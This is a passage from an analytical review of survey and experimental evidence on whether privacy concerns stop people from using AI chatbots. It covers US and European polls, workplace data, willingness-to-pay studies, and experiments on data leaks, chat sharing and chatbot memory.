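Most non-users gave several reasons for not using chatbots, so it would be wrong to conclude that 28% of adults would use them if they trusted companies with their data. The percentages for the major reasons add up to 191%, which means the average non-user chose almost two, and at least 14% must have chosen both privacy and lack of interest (60% + 54% − 100%).

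Only about 17% of non-users did not give lack of interest as even a minor reason. So at most 17% of non-users, or 9% of all adults, can be people who worry about their data but are otherwise interested in using a chatbot. The others might still not want to use one even if privacy improved. But the two reasons can be hard to separate. For example, a woman who would like help with her tax return, but would never show a company her accounts, might reasonably tell Pew that she isn't interested.

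The fixed list may also have affected the answers. Some people who had never thought about privacy probably agreed that it was a reason once they saw it listed. Others had a reason that Pew didn't offer, such as an employer's ban or a fear that AI will destroy jobs, and could choose only from the listed ones.

People can also cite privacy concerns to justify a choice they have already made. Suppose Frank, a retired electrician, has never felt the need for a chatbot. When a pollster asks whether concern about his personal information is a reason, he may say yes because it sounds more considered than "I never got round to it". He may sincerely dislike how companies treat data, but if he still wouldn't use a chatbot that deleted every message immediately, that dislike isn't the reason he doesn't use one.

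### A different question in Europe

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, got a very different result by asking people for their main reason for not using generative AI. In 2025, a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used it in the previous three months. Of those who had not, 64% said they had no need for it and only 7% gave privacy and security concerns as their main reason, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). Sampling error can't explain the gap with Pew, because the European survey covered around 330,000 people, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools*.

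Figures from Spain suggest that much of the difference comes from how the question was asked. Spain's national statistics institute, INE, reports the same kinds of reasons, but its percentages add up to more than 200%, so people could evidently give several. In the INE figures, 43.8% of non-users cited concern about privacy, security or protection.

| Reason for not using AI | US, a major reason | US, major or minor | EU, main reason | Spain, any reason |
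| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No interest or no need | 60% | 83% | 64% | 67% |
| Privacy or security | 54% | 79% | 7% | 44% |
| Doesn't know how | 29% | 55% | 14% | 43% |
| Didn't know the tools existed | Not offered | Not offered | 9% | 25% |
| Doesn't trust the accuracy | 45% | 76% | Not offered | Not offered |

About two-thirds of non-users say they have no need for AI, whether the survey lets them give one reason or several, but far more cite privacy when they can give several. The most likely explanation is that privacy is a common second reason but rarely the first. However, the surveys covered different populations, and Spaniards, other Europeans and Americans may differ in their reasons. The American question was also about chatbots in general, while the European ones covered only the previous three months, so a European who stopped using AI more than three months earlier could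 count as a non-user.

People who have never heard of generative AI can hardly cite privacy as a reason for not using it. Among Spanish non-users who had not finished primary school, 43.8% didn't know that generative AI existed, and only 22.7% cited privacy. Among those who had finished upper secondary school, 23.3% didn't know it existed, and 47.0% cited privacy. As more people hear about AI, the share of non-users who cite privacy could therefore rise even if nobody who already knew about AI becomes more worried.

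### Rising use

Chatbot use in the US has grown without a fall in distrust of how companies use AI, which suggests that privacy concern is not a firm barrier to use. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share with little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly stayed at 59%.

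Pew changed its question between the two surveys. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes to the old question but would probably say no to the new one, so the change is more likely to have understated the growth than exaggerated it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which uses another American probability panel, also shows growth, with the share of people who never used AI in their personal lives falling from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. NORC asked about all kinds of AI, which may be why it found fewer non-users than Pew.

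Steady distrust could still have slowed the growth. Perhaps 60% of adults would now use chatbots if everyone trusted the companies. The trend rules out only the stronger claim that people won't start using chatbots until they stop worrying.

Differences by age are another reason to doubt that claim. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and also the most negative about AI, with 48% expecting it to harm society. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% use chatbots and 35% expect harm to society. But these figures compare groups, and the young people who use chatbots may not be the ones who expect harm. The age groups also differ in other ways. Among adults under 30, 66% have heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over, and many young people encounter AI at college or in their first job.

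Women are more negative than men about AI's effects, yet Pew Research Center found that the share of women who use chatbots rose from 28% to 47% in two years, while the share of men rose from 39% to 50%, narrowing the gap from 11 points to three. Men are still more likely to use chatbots every day (27% versus 20%), so if women's doubts hold them back, the effect is now mostly on how often they use chatbots.

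### How many users share the worry

Pew Research Center (2026) reported that 71% of respondents expect AI to make their personal information less secure. Even if every non-user is among them, at least 41% of chatbot users must expect this too, and the true share is probably higher.

For fewer than half of users to expect less security, more than 91% of non-users would have to expect it:

(71 − 0.5 × 49) / 51 = 0.91

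That is possible but hard to believe, since only 79% of non-users said concern about their personal information was even a minor reason for not using AI. Most American chatbot users probably also expect AI to make their personal information less secure.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 government and other public-sector employees in the UK, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Among both those who used AI at work and those who did not, more than 70% were concerned about its security and privacy. The two groups differed far more in optimism: 75% of users were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with fewer than 40% of non-users.

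The researchers counted 74% of respondents as having used AI, but these include 11% who had since stopped. An employee who gave up a chatbot because she feared for her clients' records would therefore count as a user with privacy concerns, which could hide some of the difference between users and non-users. The participants were volunteers from Prolific, the site that the Duke researchers used, and 64% were under 40. The results were not weighted, so they describe these volunteers better than they describe public employees in general.

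Regional differences give some support to the idea that concern discourages use. In the EU, 81% of respondents were concerned about security and privacy and 65% had used generative AI, while in South Africa the figures were 62% and 84%. However, the South African sample had more young people, supervisors and technology workers, who all tend to use AI more.

People who use chatbots often can also worry about the privacy of their chats. Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 people, most of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. On average, they agreed that they had privacy concerns about their conversations with it and disagreed that those conversations would remain private. In *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia*, AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues (2026) also found widespread privacy concern among 330 participants, 93% of whom used generative AI. With only 24 non-users, the survey can hardly show whether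 non-users worry more.

Trust in AI's answers differs much more sharply between users and non-users. NORC found that 80% of people who used AI daily had at least some trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of those who never used it. People may come to trust AI by using it, or they may avoid it because they don't trust it.

### Statistical models of intention

Another approach is to score how concerned each person is about privacy and how keen they are to use AI, then measure how closely the scores are related. In a meta-analysis, *The influence of privacy concern on AI adoption*, Thompson and Mullins (2025) pooled the results of studies from the period since ChatGPT's release. They found a correlation of −0.32, meaning that people more concerned about privacy tended to adopt AI less.

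Squaring the correlation gives 0.10, so differences in privacy concern account for about 10% of the variation in adoption. If scores for concern and adoption both follow a bell curve, about 60% of the less concerned half of people would be keener than average to adopt AI, compared with about 40% of the more concerned half. That difference would matter to a company with millions of potential customers, but it would be a poor predictor of what any one person will do.

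The pooled studies had only 644 participants, fewer than many single surveys. If those participants were one random sample, the plausible range for the correlation would be about −0.25 to −0.39. The studies' similar results are reassuring, but with only a handful of studies, this could be because similar people answered similar questions. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, a meta-analysis of privacy concern in general, draws on a far larger body of research, with 305 papers from three decades.

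At least one study found the opposite pattern. *Understanding ChatGPT adoption among medical students* reports that students who worried more about privacy were more likely to intend to use ChatGPT (a correlation of +0.356). After the researchers accounted for other characteristics, the relationship shrank to 0.099, which could be due to chance (p = 0.191). They suggest that students who follow technology closely may know more about both its uses and its dangers. If so, interest in technology could produce a positive correlation even if worry itself made students slightly less willing to use ChatGPT.

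*Behavioral intention to use mental health chatbots in Saudi Arabia* also found no clear link between privacy concern and intended use. Many participants worried about privacy and data security, but a combined score for perceived barriers did not predict whether they intended to use such a chatbot once the model included other factors. The score mixed privacy with doubts about clinical quality and fear of dependence, so it could have hidden an effect of privacy alone.

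Adding other factors to a statistical model can also hide a real effect. For example, a man might not tell a chatbot about his panic attacks because he doesn't trust the company that runs it. He will probably rate the chatbot as less useful, since it can't help with a problem he won't describe. A model that compares people who find chatbots equally useful will attribute his reluctance to low usefulness, even though privacy concern caused it.

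Usefulness has a better-documented link with intention. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) drew on 119 studies of universities and found a coefficient of 0.33 between how useful people thought generative AI was and whether they intended to use it. This is not directly comparable with the −0.32 for privacy, because the 0.33 is adjusted for other factors and the −0.32 is not. The researchers pooled six relationships, none of which involved privacy. For four of the six, results varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find no effect.

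The same analysis found a coefficient of 0.52 between intending to use AI and using it, so intentions are an imperfect guide to behaviour. If privacy concern had a correlation of −0.32 with intention and affected use only through intention, its correlation with use would be about −0.32 × 0.52 = −0.17, which would account for roughly 3% of the variation in use. This is only a rough illustration, because the two numbers come from different studies of different people.

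Privacy concern may affect people's distrust of AI more than their use of it. *Dark Side of Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 109,758 participants, looked at customers' reactions to AI in services. Privacy and security risk, along with ethical risk, were the strongest predictors of distrust, and distrust predicted resistance to AI. But people may still use a service they distrust if it is useful enough, as the privacy calculus would predict.

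In most research of this kind, people rate their privacy concern and their intention to use AI in the same questionnaire. Someone who has already decided against AI may rate every danger more highly.

### Firms and workplaces

European firms rank privacy higher among obstacles to using AI than European individuals do. In Eurostat's 2025 data, the largest obstacle for firms was a lack of technical expertise, followed by concern about breaching data protection and privacy (Markeviciute, 2026, *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*).

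| Reason for not using AI | Firms with 50–249 employees | Firms with 250 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Data protection and privacy | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Lack of suitable data | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Ethical considerations | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 2.1% | 1.6% |

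Markeviciute goes too far in taking the last row to mean that most firms understand that AI might be useful to them. The figures for medium-sized firms add up to 50%, so at least half of those firms gave none of these reasons, which doesn't show what they think of AI. The low totals also mean that the 8% should not be compared with Pew's 54%, which is a share of non-users only.

A firm's privacy concerns also differ from an individual's. Frank worries about his own details, while a hospital or insurer worries about breaking the law when it handles other people's. Larger firms tend to hold more customer records and employ more lawyers, which may be why they cite data protection and legal uncertainty a little more often than smaller firms do.

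Firms, too, may report an obstacle to using AI and still use it. Danish and Finnish firms were among the most likely to report a lack of expertise, although their countries are usually among Europe's leaders in using AI. Perhaps firms notice what they lack once they seriously consider the technology. Across the EU, the share of firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the European Data Portal.

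Some employers have banned chatbots after a leak. In May 2023, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices because engineers put internal source code into ChatGPT. A ban like this can make people non-users at work even if they have no worries about privacy, like Ruth, the bookkeeper whose employer blocks chatbots.

Staff may also use AI that their employer hasn't provided. In the EU part of the public-sector survey, 65% of workers had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. Esnaashari and colleagues point out that workers without an approved tool are probably using consumer products on consumer terms. Those terms often let the provider train on chats by default, so an employer that holds off on adopting AI because of privacy concerns may have less control over its data than one that buys a business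 account.

Among software engineers, privacy seems to be more a problem in using AI than a reason to avoid it. Giray, Demirörs and colleagues surveyed 204 engineers in 38 countries for *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) and found that 80% used generative AI regularly. The others mainly cited a lack of skills or time, no perceived need, or immature tools. Security and privacy were among the main challenges of using generative AI, along with unreliable output and the time needed to check it.

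### Using AI while holding back

A person who worries about her data can stop using a chatbot, use it less often, avoid sensitive subjects or leave out identifying details. Surveys that only divide people into users and non-users miss all of these changes except stopping, and they may miss that too if they count former users as users.

In the public-sector survey, the 11% who had stopped using AI were about one in seven of those who had ever tried it at work. People stop for many reasons, including a new job or a disappointing tool, so the share who stopped over privacy must be smaller. About half of American chatbot users use one every day, so the other half could include many people who limit their use without stopping.

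Pew's figures on what people do with chatbots give some idea of how many users avoid sensitive subjects. Pew reports each activity as a share of all adults, but dividing that by the share of adults who use chatbots gives a rough percentage for users alone.

| Age | Use chatbots | Users who search for information | Users who get medical advice | Users who get emotional support or advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
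| 18–29 | 66% | 82% | 41% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 87% | 41% | 21% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 88% | 40% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 87% | 48% | 9% |

In every age group, more than four in five chatbot users search for information with it, but only 40% to 48% ask it for medical advice. Some of the rest are surely being careful, but others are healthy or prefer to ask a doctor. Older people are much less likely to use chatbots, yet those who do are at least as likely as younger users to ask about their health. If privacy concern explained most of the age gap in use, older users might be less willing to ask about something so personal. Older users do seek emotional support from chatbots less often, which could reflect caution, less need or a preference for talking to people.

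Women expect more harm from AI than men do, but about 23% of female users get emotional support or advice from chatbots, compared with 16% of male users.

There is less evidence on how many people leave details out. *Decoding user disclosure intentions in generative AI* (2026) surveyed 1,034 users in China and found that they were less willing to disclose personal information if they were more concerned about privacy, and more willing if they had more trust. This fits the pattern on social media, where concern predicts what people share better than whether they join. But the study measured intentions rather than actual disclosure.

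Fewer people seem to change their settings, which would let them keep asking personal questions while limiting how the company uses those questions. In the British survey by Malki and colleagues, 7% of regular users had opted out of having their data used for training. Only a few of the 18 people in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* had changed such a setting, even though the participants had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health and lacked confidence that their data was protected.

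## Experiments on what people choose when their data is at risk

Unlike surveys, randomised experiments can show whether worry about privacy keeps people from using AI. Researchers can't ethically leak participants' real secrets, so they use milder substitutes, such as a small loss of money, an imaginary subscription or an invented message.

### A leak that costs 60 cents

Erlei and colleagues recruited 610 people from an online panel of volunteers and gave them real money that they could lose if their data leaked. Participants first stated their gender, age, income range and other details. They also answered questions that measured their patience, their willingness to take risks and how they would split money with a stranger.

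They then went shopping on an imaginary website, where they earned coins worth two cents each. They earned 20 coins for choosing a standard basket of products and 35 for one personalised by AI, but choosing the personalised basket meant clicking a button that sent the AI three facts about them. Some people had to send their gender, age and income range, and others their preferences about patience, risk and generosity. The researchers warned both groups that the data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would charge them 30 coins more in the next stage.

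A third group could lose the same amount of money without a leak. They also had to send their gender, age and income range to use the AI, but a lottery decided whether they would pay a 30-coin surcharge. The potential loss and its odds were the same in both groups, so if fewer people chose the AI when a leak was possible, they must have disliked something about the leak besides its cost. Everyone who chose the AI had to share data, so the experiment measures fear of a leak rather than reluctance to share data with an AI.

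The researchers also varied what people knew about the chance of losing the 30 coins. Half knew it was 30%, while the others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. At 30%, the AI basket was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, compared with 20 for the standard basket. Even at 50%, the AI basket was worth as much on average as the standard one.

| Chance of losing 30 coins | Chose AI, lottery only | Chose AI, preferences could leak | Chose AI, gender, age and income could leak |
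| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Between 10% and 50% | 56% | 42% | 34% |

When people knew the odds of a leak, the threat had no detectable effect on whether they chose the AI. When they knew only the range, the threat reduced the share choosing the AI from 56% to 42% if the data at risk were their preferences (χ² = 3.89, p = 0.048) and to 34% if the data were their gender, age and income (χ² = 9.77, p = 0.002). The difference between the two kinds of data could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

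Ambiguity aversion can't explain this on its own, because people facing only a lottery were no less willing to choose the AI when the odds were vague. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who saw a range assumed the highest risk in it. Someone who assumes a 50% chance of a leak expects to gain nothing from the AI, so even a slight dislike of leaks would put her off. At a known 30%, her dislike would have to outweigh an expected gain of six coins, or 12 cents. In a questionnaire afterwards, people in the leak groups reported feeling more betrayed by a leak than the lottery groups did by a surcharge.

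Each group had only about 100 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The 22-point drop for gender, age and income could be from about 9 to 35 points, and the 14-point drop for preferences could be close to zero. It is even less certain that the risk of a leak deters more people when the odds are vague, because this means comparing two uncertain drops. If exactly half of each group chose the AI at a known 30% risk, the extra drop under vague odds would be between about 3 and 41 points for gender, age and income, and could be zero for preferences.

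Participants were then offered a product by the pricing algorithm before they knew whether their data had leaked. The product was worth 150 coins to them, and they marked which of 11 prices between 50 and 150 they would accept. The algorithm charged 100 coins normally and 130 after a leak or a surcharge. If a participant rejected the price, neither side earned anything. Participants could therefore punish an algorithm that exploited their data by refusing to pay 130, but they refused about as often when facing a leak as when facing a lottery.

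### Bids for a privacy label

Participants also bid for a privacy label that would guarantee no leak in a second round with a new AI and a new seller. The lottery groups bid to avoid the surcharge instead. Everyone could bid between 0 and 30 coins, and a computer then drew a random price from the same range. Anyone who had bid at least that price got what they had bid for and paid the price drawn, not their own bid. This method gave participants a reason to bid what the protection was worth to them, because a lower bid could lose it at a price they would have accepted, and a higher bid could make them pay more than it was worth.

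People who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins, compared with 13.6 for those who had refused it. Nobody had a financial reason to bid more than 15, because the AI basket was worth only 15 coins more than the standard one. Non-users should have bid about 15, since the label would remove their reason for refusing, and users should have bid less, because they had already accepted the risk.

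The bids are weak evidence for Erlei and colleagues' conclusion that people are willing to pay for certainty about privacy. The lottery groups bid about as much to avoid a surcharge as the other groups did to avoid a leak, so the bids don't show a special demand for privacy. People who picked a number between 0 and 30 at random would also average 15, close to the theoretical best bid.

People could change their bids after learning the outcome, and these changes are more informative. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by an average of 3.65 coins if the leak revealed their preferences and 2.86 coins if it revealed their gender, age and income. Those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. The increase is worth only six or seven cents, but it suggests that the leak bothered people in a way that an equally expensive surcharge did not.

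In the second round, people who had suffered a leak were much more likely than the others to choose the AI. The researchers suggest that people may get used to leaks or become resigned to them. However, only people who chose the AI in the first round could suffer a leak, so this group was already more inclined to use it. A fairer test would compare them with first-round users whose data had stayed safe. Of the people who bought the label, 80% chose the AI, compared with 43% of those who did not. Part of that gap probably also reflects this earlier preference for the AI, since first-round users bid more for the label.

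The label in this experiment was perfectly reliable, and participants had no reason to doubt it. A real certificate can't guarantee that a company will never have a breach, so it would probably reassure fewer people.

### Prices for three guarantees

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, estimated what users would pay for particular protections. In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 American adults from Prolific who had used an AI assistant in the past month, and weighted the results to match the estimated age and education of American AI users.

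Each person made six choices between two imaginary plans, with the option of rejecting both. Four features of the plans varied at random: the monthly price, whether humans would review conversations, whether the company would train on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content. Because these features varied independently, Zou could estimate each one's effect on people's choices.

The statistical model, called a conditional logit, gives each plan a score that rises with attractive features and falls with price. If plan A scores a and plan B scores b, the predicted chance that someone picks A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which is 50% when the scores are equal. To express a feature's value in dollars, Zou divided its effect on the score by the effect of one dollar:

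willingness to pay = feature coefficient / price coefficient

For example, if a guarantee against human review adds 0.448 to a plan's score and each extra dollar takes away 0.04, the guarantee is worth 0.448 / 0.04 = $11.20 a month, which is Zou's estimate. The other two guarantees were worth less: $6.46 for avoiding sponsored answers and $2.97 for avoiding training.

Suppose plan A costs $15 a month and has no human review, but the company trains on users' chats. Plan B costs $8 a month and has no training, but staff may read the chats. Neither plan includes sponsored answers. Plan A's protection is worth $8.23 more than plan B's ($11.20 − $2.97), but plan A costs $7 more, so it comes out $1.23 ahead. With the same illustrative price effect of 0.04, about 51% of people would choose plan A. If its price rose to $20, it would be $3.77 behind, and about 46% would choose it.

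Each extra dollar reduced the chance of choosing a plan by only about one percentage point. People named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices, more than any other factor. But the plans were imaginary, and people might have weighed price more heavily if they had to pay. Zou calculates the dollar values by dividing by the price effect, so if real customers were twice as sensitive to price and cared just as much about privacy, the three values would halve to $5.60, $3.23 and about $1.49. Their order would stay the same, so it is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

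Zou points out that public debate focuses on training, although users value avoiding it least. Zou suggests that users may be picturing an employer, a contractor or a government official reading their words, but we can't tell from their choices alone whom they had in mind. A complete guarantee against human review would also go further than the big companies' policies, which let staff read some chats even after a user opts out of training.

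People would pay more to protect sensitive tasks. The value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 a month for tasks people did not consider sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, and the value of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35. The value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed about the same. The privacy calculus predicts people will pay more when they have more to lose.

Only 18% of these users had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Some may have exaggerated what they would pay in the hypothetical choices, but others may never have found a suitable plan to buy.

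The survey can't show whether a privacy guarantee would persuade non-users to start, because Zou included only users in these estimates. Zou also left out the choices in which people rejected both plans. Some of those people may have cared most about privacy and found neither plan safe enough.

### Knowledge, worry and a warning at the right moment

In a separate part of the survey, Zou examined how users who protect their privacy differ from those who don't. Zou counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken: using temporary chats, deleting their history, controlling the chatbot's memory, using it while signed out, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their own assistant was trained on those conversations.

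Among otherwise similar people, those who knew their provider's training policy had taken 0.34 more protective steps on average. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more steps. Zou attributes the gap between concern and action to a lack of information. The oldest users were about half as likely as the youngest to know about training policies, though concern hardly varied with age.

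But the comparison depends on the units. A two-point difference in concern matters as much as knowing the policy, and someone with the highest concern would have taken about 0.67 more steps than someone with the lowest. The statistical evidence for the two links is also about equally strong (t = 5.8 for concern and 6.1 for knowledge). Anyone who wants to change behaviour may still do better to target knowledge, since most users are already worried and most don't know the policy.

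This part of the study was not an experiment, so cause and effect may be reversed. Someone who opens the settings menu to delete their history, for example, may learn about the training policy there. All the factors in the model, including age, income and education, together explained only 18% of the differences in how many steps people took.

People who know how to protect sensitive information from a chatbot may still share it. The ten computer science students in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* all said beforehand that people could protect such information by keeping it out of the chat. They then used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and searching contracts. The documents contained invented names, addresses and social security numbers, which the researchers encouraged the students to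 treat as real. Eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy in this session and gave the chatbot most of the sensitive details.

In a second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a name, email address, phone number, home address, social security number or date of birth. It let the student remove the detail, make it vaguer or replace it with a fake one. This time, the students removed or disguised most of the sensitive information.

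The panel probably helped, but the design can't show how much. The session with the panel always came second, when the students had more practice and may have guessed what the researchers were interested in. They also knew the data was invented, which may be why so many ignored it at first. A better test would give the panel to a random half of the students in the first session.

Some evidence suggests that the students learned from it. At least a week later, all ten mentioned disguising individual details to protect themselves, up from three before the study. They learned little from the panel's written questions and answers about privacy, which only two opened and one partly read. A short warning when someone presses "send" may therefore change behaviour more than a longer explanation that users have to look for.

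Two students also found the frequent warnings tedious, especially when the panel flagged information they didn't think was sensitive. The panel checked only for identifying details, so it would not have flagged the bus driver's question about his blood-pressure tablets.

### Which uses of chats people accept

Tran and colleagues studied what makes it acceptable to share chatbot conversations. Their 300 participants, all American ChatGPT users, each read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied the recipient and its location, the purpose, the topic of the conversations and three safeguards: consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details. Participants rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, which produced 9,000 judgments.

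Safeguards made sharing slightly less objectionable, but the average participant rated even a well-protected case below neutral. The average rating was about 41 when an American hospital received anonymised conversations to improve people's experience with AI, after users were asked for consent and identifying details were removed. The rating fell by 4.2 points if users weren't told about the collection, 2.0 if identifying details remained and 1.4 if the conversations weren't anonymised. Without any of the three safeguards, it would be about 34.

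Telling users about the collection scored only 0.4 points lower than asking for their consent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may see little point in being asked if they expect the company to collect the data anyway, or they may only have wanted to be told.

Who received the data made no detectable difference. Sharing with an insurance company scored 0.3 points higher than sharing with a hospital, with a plausible range from about 1.9 points lower to 2.5 points higher. The purpose made no clear difference either, even between personalising ads and studying AI's risks to society. The finding about recipients is surprising because some of the Duke interviewees specifically feared insurers. Participants may have objected so strongly to any sharing that the recipient hardly mattered, or they may have stopped noticing small changes after reading a dozen nearly identical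 paragraphs.

The researchers also asked people whether they would trade their data for a premium chatbot subscription worth $200 a month. On the same scale, average willingness was 25 for access to their email, 27 for access to their device and 37 for their search history. Only chatbot history scored above neutral, at 61. Answers varied widely, so some people would have accepted the other trades. But the low averages are a problem for companies that want to sell AI agents, which need access to email and files to be useful.

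The 61 for chatbot history fits Zou's finding that users would pay only $2.97 a month to avoid training. The refusal to trade email access for a $200 plan seems harder to reconcile with such a small sum, but email is a different kind of data, and giving data up is different from paying to protect it. Erlei and colleagues cite earlier research in which people demanded substantial payment to reveal sensitive facts but would not pay comparatively small amounts to protect them. A company could therefore get very different estimates of what privacy is worth depending on whether it asks people how much they would accept to reveal data or how much they would pay to protect it.

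### When an AI passes on the message

In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people object more to an AI agent sharing personal information than to a person doing the same. They recruited 169 Americans through Prolific and told a random half that the sender's AI assistant was sending the messages automatically, and the other half that the sender was writing them. Participants also took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about.

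Most of them judged ten scenarios, each with nine versions of a message that differed in detail and in how easily the person could be identified. In one scenario, someone tells a mutual friend about a woman who survived violence from a partner. The least revealing version says only that an unnamed friend is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing gives her name, where she jogs and the organisation whose meeting she attended.

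Participants were less willing to accept names and other identifying details when an AI sent the message, though they did not accept fewer messages overall. When senders were sharing their own information, recipients were 28 to 30 percentage points less likely to accept a message containing a name if an AI sent it. The drop was 13 to 15 points when the message was about someone else. But recipients were 14 to 16 points more likely to accept a detailed message about an unidentified person if an AI sent it.

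These differences for recipients come from an exploratory analysis and are less certain than they look. Each combination of role and sender had only about 28 people, and the researchers averaged their answers for each scenario before comparing the groups, so a few unusual people could have shifted the results for many scenarios at once. The general finding that an AI makes people more sensitive to identification is more reliable, because it also appeared in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between individuals.

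People who like AI in general were no more willing to let it share information. A general wish for privacy did not predict how many messages people would accept overall, but it did predict how they responded to specific details. When messages were about other people, those with a strong wish for privacy accepted an estimated 15% of the ones that named someone, compared with 25% among those with a weaker wish. Both groups accepted more than 70% of anonymous messages. This supports Solove's view that people's attitudes matter more for particular uses of data than for sharing in general.

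Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, used the same participants' answers to test whether an AI agent could learn what a person would accept. After seeing a person's answers to six earlier scenarios, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted their answer to a new one 72% of the time. Always guessing "yes" would have been right about half the time. An agent with the same accuracy as GPT-5.4 would misjudge more than one message in four. Newer models may do better, but the same person often made different choices in different situations, which limits how much past choices can help.

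### A chatbot that remembers

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which reports a trial at Google DeepMind, suggests that a product's design can change how much people reveal without their noticing, whereas the privacy calculus assumes that people decide how much to reveal. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first kept nothing between sessions, the second received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a questionnaire about the user.

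People in all three groups said their conversations became deeper and more intimate over the five days, and the groups did not differ. But the number of personal disclosures in the messages, counted by software, rose faster with the chatbot that remembered, by about 0.25 per session compared with 0.16 without memory. Over the whole trial, people averaged 3.34 disclosures with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

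The memory effect needs confirmation because the faster rise was found in an exploratory analysis, and the researchers ran enough of these that some would probably look significant by chance. They also counted a favourite film and a history of abuse as one disclosure each, so the count does not show whether people revealed anything more dangerous. If the effect is real, it may be because a chatbot with memory can follow up on what people told it earlier, for example by asking how an argument ended.

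People who used the personalised versions did not regret sharing information any more than the others. By the end, participants in all three groups found it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI than they had at the start. The trial had no group that spent the five days without a chatbot, so the researchers can't be sure that the conversations caused the change.

The participants had also shown that they were willing to share, since all of them had completed a questionnaire about their lives. The researchers excluded 82 people whose answers were too sparse or too uniform. They did this to remove careless participants, but it could also have removed some who skipped questions to protect their privacy. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, since Gemini can remember past chats.

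### Realism, stakes and disagreements

None of the six experiments combines a representative sample with real personal data and a real danger to it.

| Experiment | Participants | What they could lose | What researchers recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised shopping basket | 610 online volunteers | Up to about a dollar, from a simulated leak | Choices that affected their pay |
| Chatbot plans | 1,999 US users of AI | Nothing | Choices between imaginary plans |
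| Sharing of ChatGPT conversations | 300 US ChatGPT users | Nothing | Ratings of imaginary scenarios |
| AI or human sender | 169 US adults | Nothing | Answers about imaginary messages |
| Privacy panel | 10 US computer science students | Nothing, because the data was invented | What they typed and said |
| Chatbot with memory | 992 online volunteers | Some privacy, because they discussed their own lives | What they typed and how they felt |

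Three of the studies suggest that people care a lot about whether someone could recognise them. Tran's participants objected less when identifying details were removed, Guo's became warier of names when an AI sent the message, and Zou's would pay more to stop people from reading their data than to stop AI from being trained on it. The studies asked different questions, which makes the pattern more convincing, but all three used imaginary situations, so they could share the same bias.

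The studies' results differ on whether the subject of a conversation matters. Zou's participants would pay much more to protect sensitive tasks, while Tran's rated sharing health conversations within half a point of sharing work conversations. This may be because Zou used people's own ratings of how sensitive their tasks were, while Tran and colleagues used broad topics. Someone who has only asked ChatGPT about a sore knee may not mind much about sharing "health" conversations.

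The studies also differ in how much they suggest people will do to protect themselves. In the shopping experiment, many people gave up a better deal when the chance of a leak was vague. In the first session of the panel study, most students didn't remove a social security number. The shoppers had just read about a possible leak and had to pass a test on the rules, while the students were concentrating on their work. Everyday chatbot use is more like what the students were doing, so experiments that begin by describing a danger probably exaggerate how often privacy affects what people do.

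None of these experiments followed people using their own AI accounts after a breach, a policy change or a ban. Doing so would better test whether privacy concern changes real behaviour. Zou recommends checking the survey's results against how people respond when companies launch privacy features or change prices.

Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT is of limited help here because it applied to people whether or not they were worried about privacy, so a fall in use would not show the effect of concern. Anthropic's 2025 decision to train on consumer chats unless users opted out would make a better test, because it did not apply to commercial customers. The company could compare how often each group used Claude before and after the announcement, and check whether consumers began to avoid subjects such as health. It could also show a clearer explanation of the policy to a random half of new users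 and count how many in each half turned training off.
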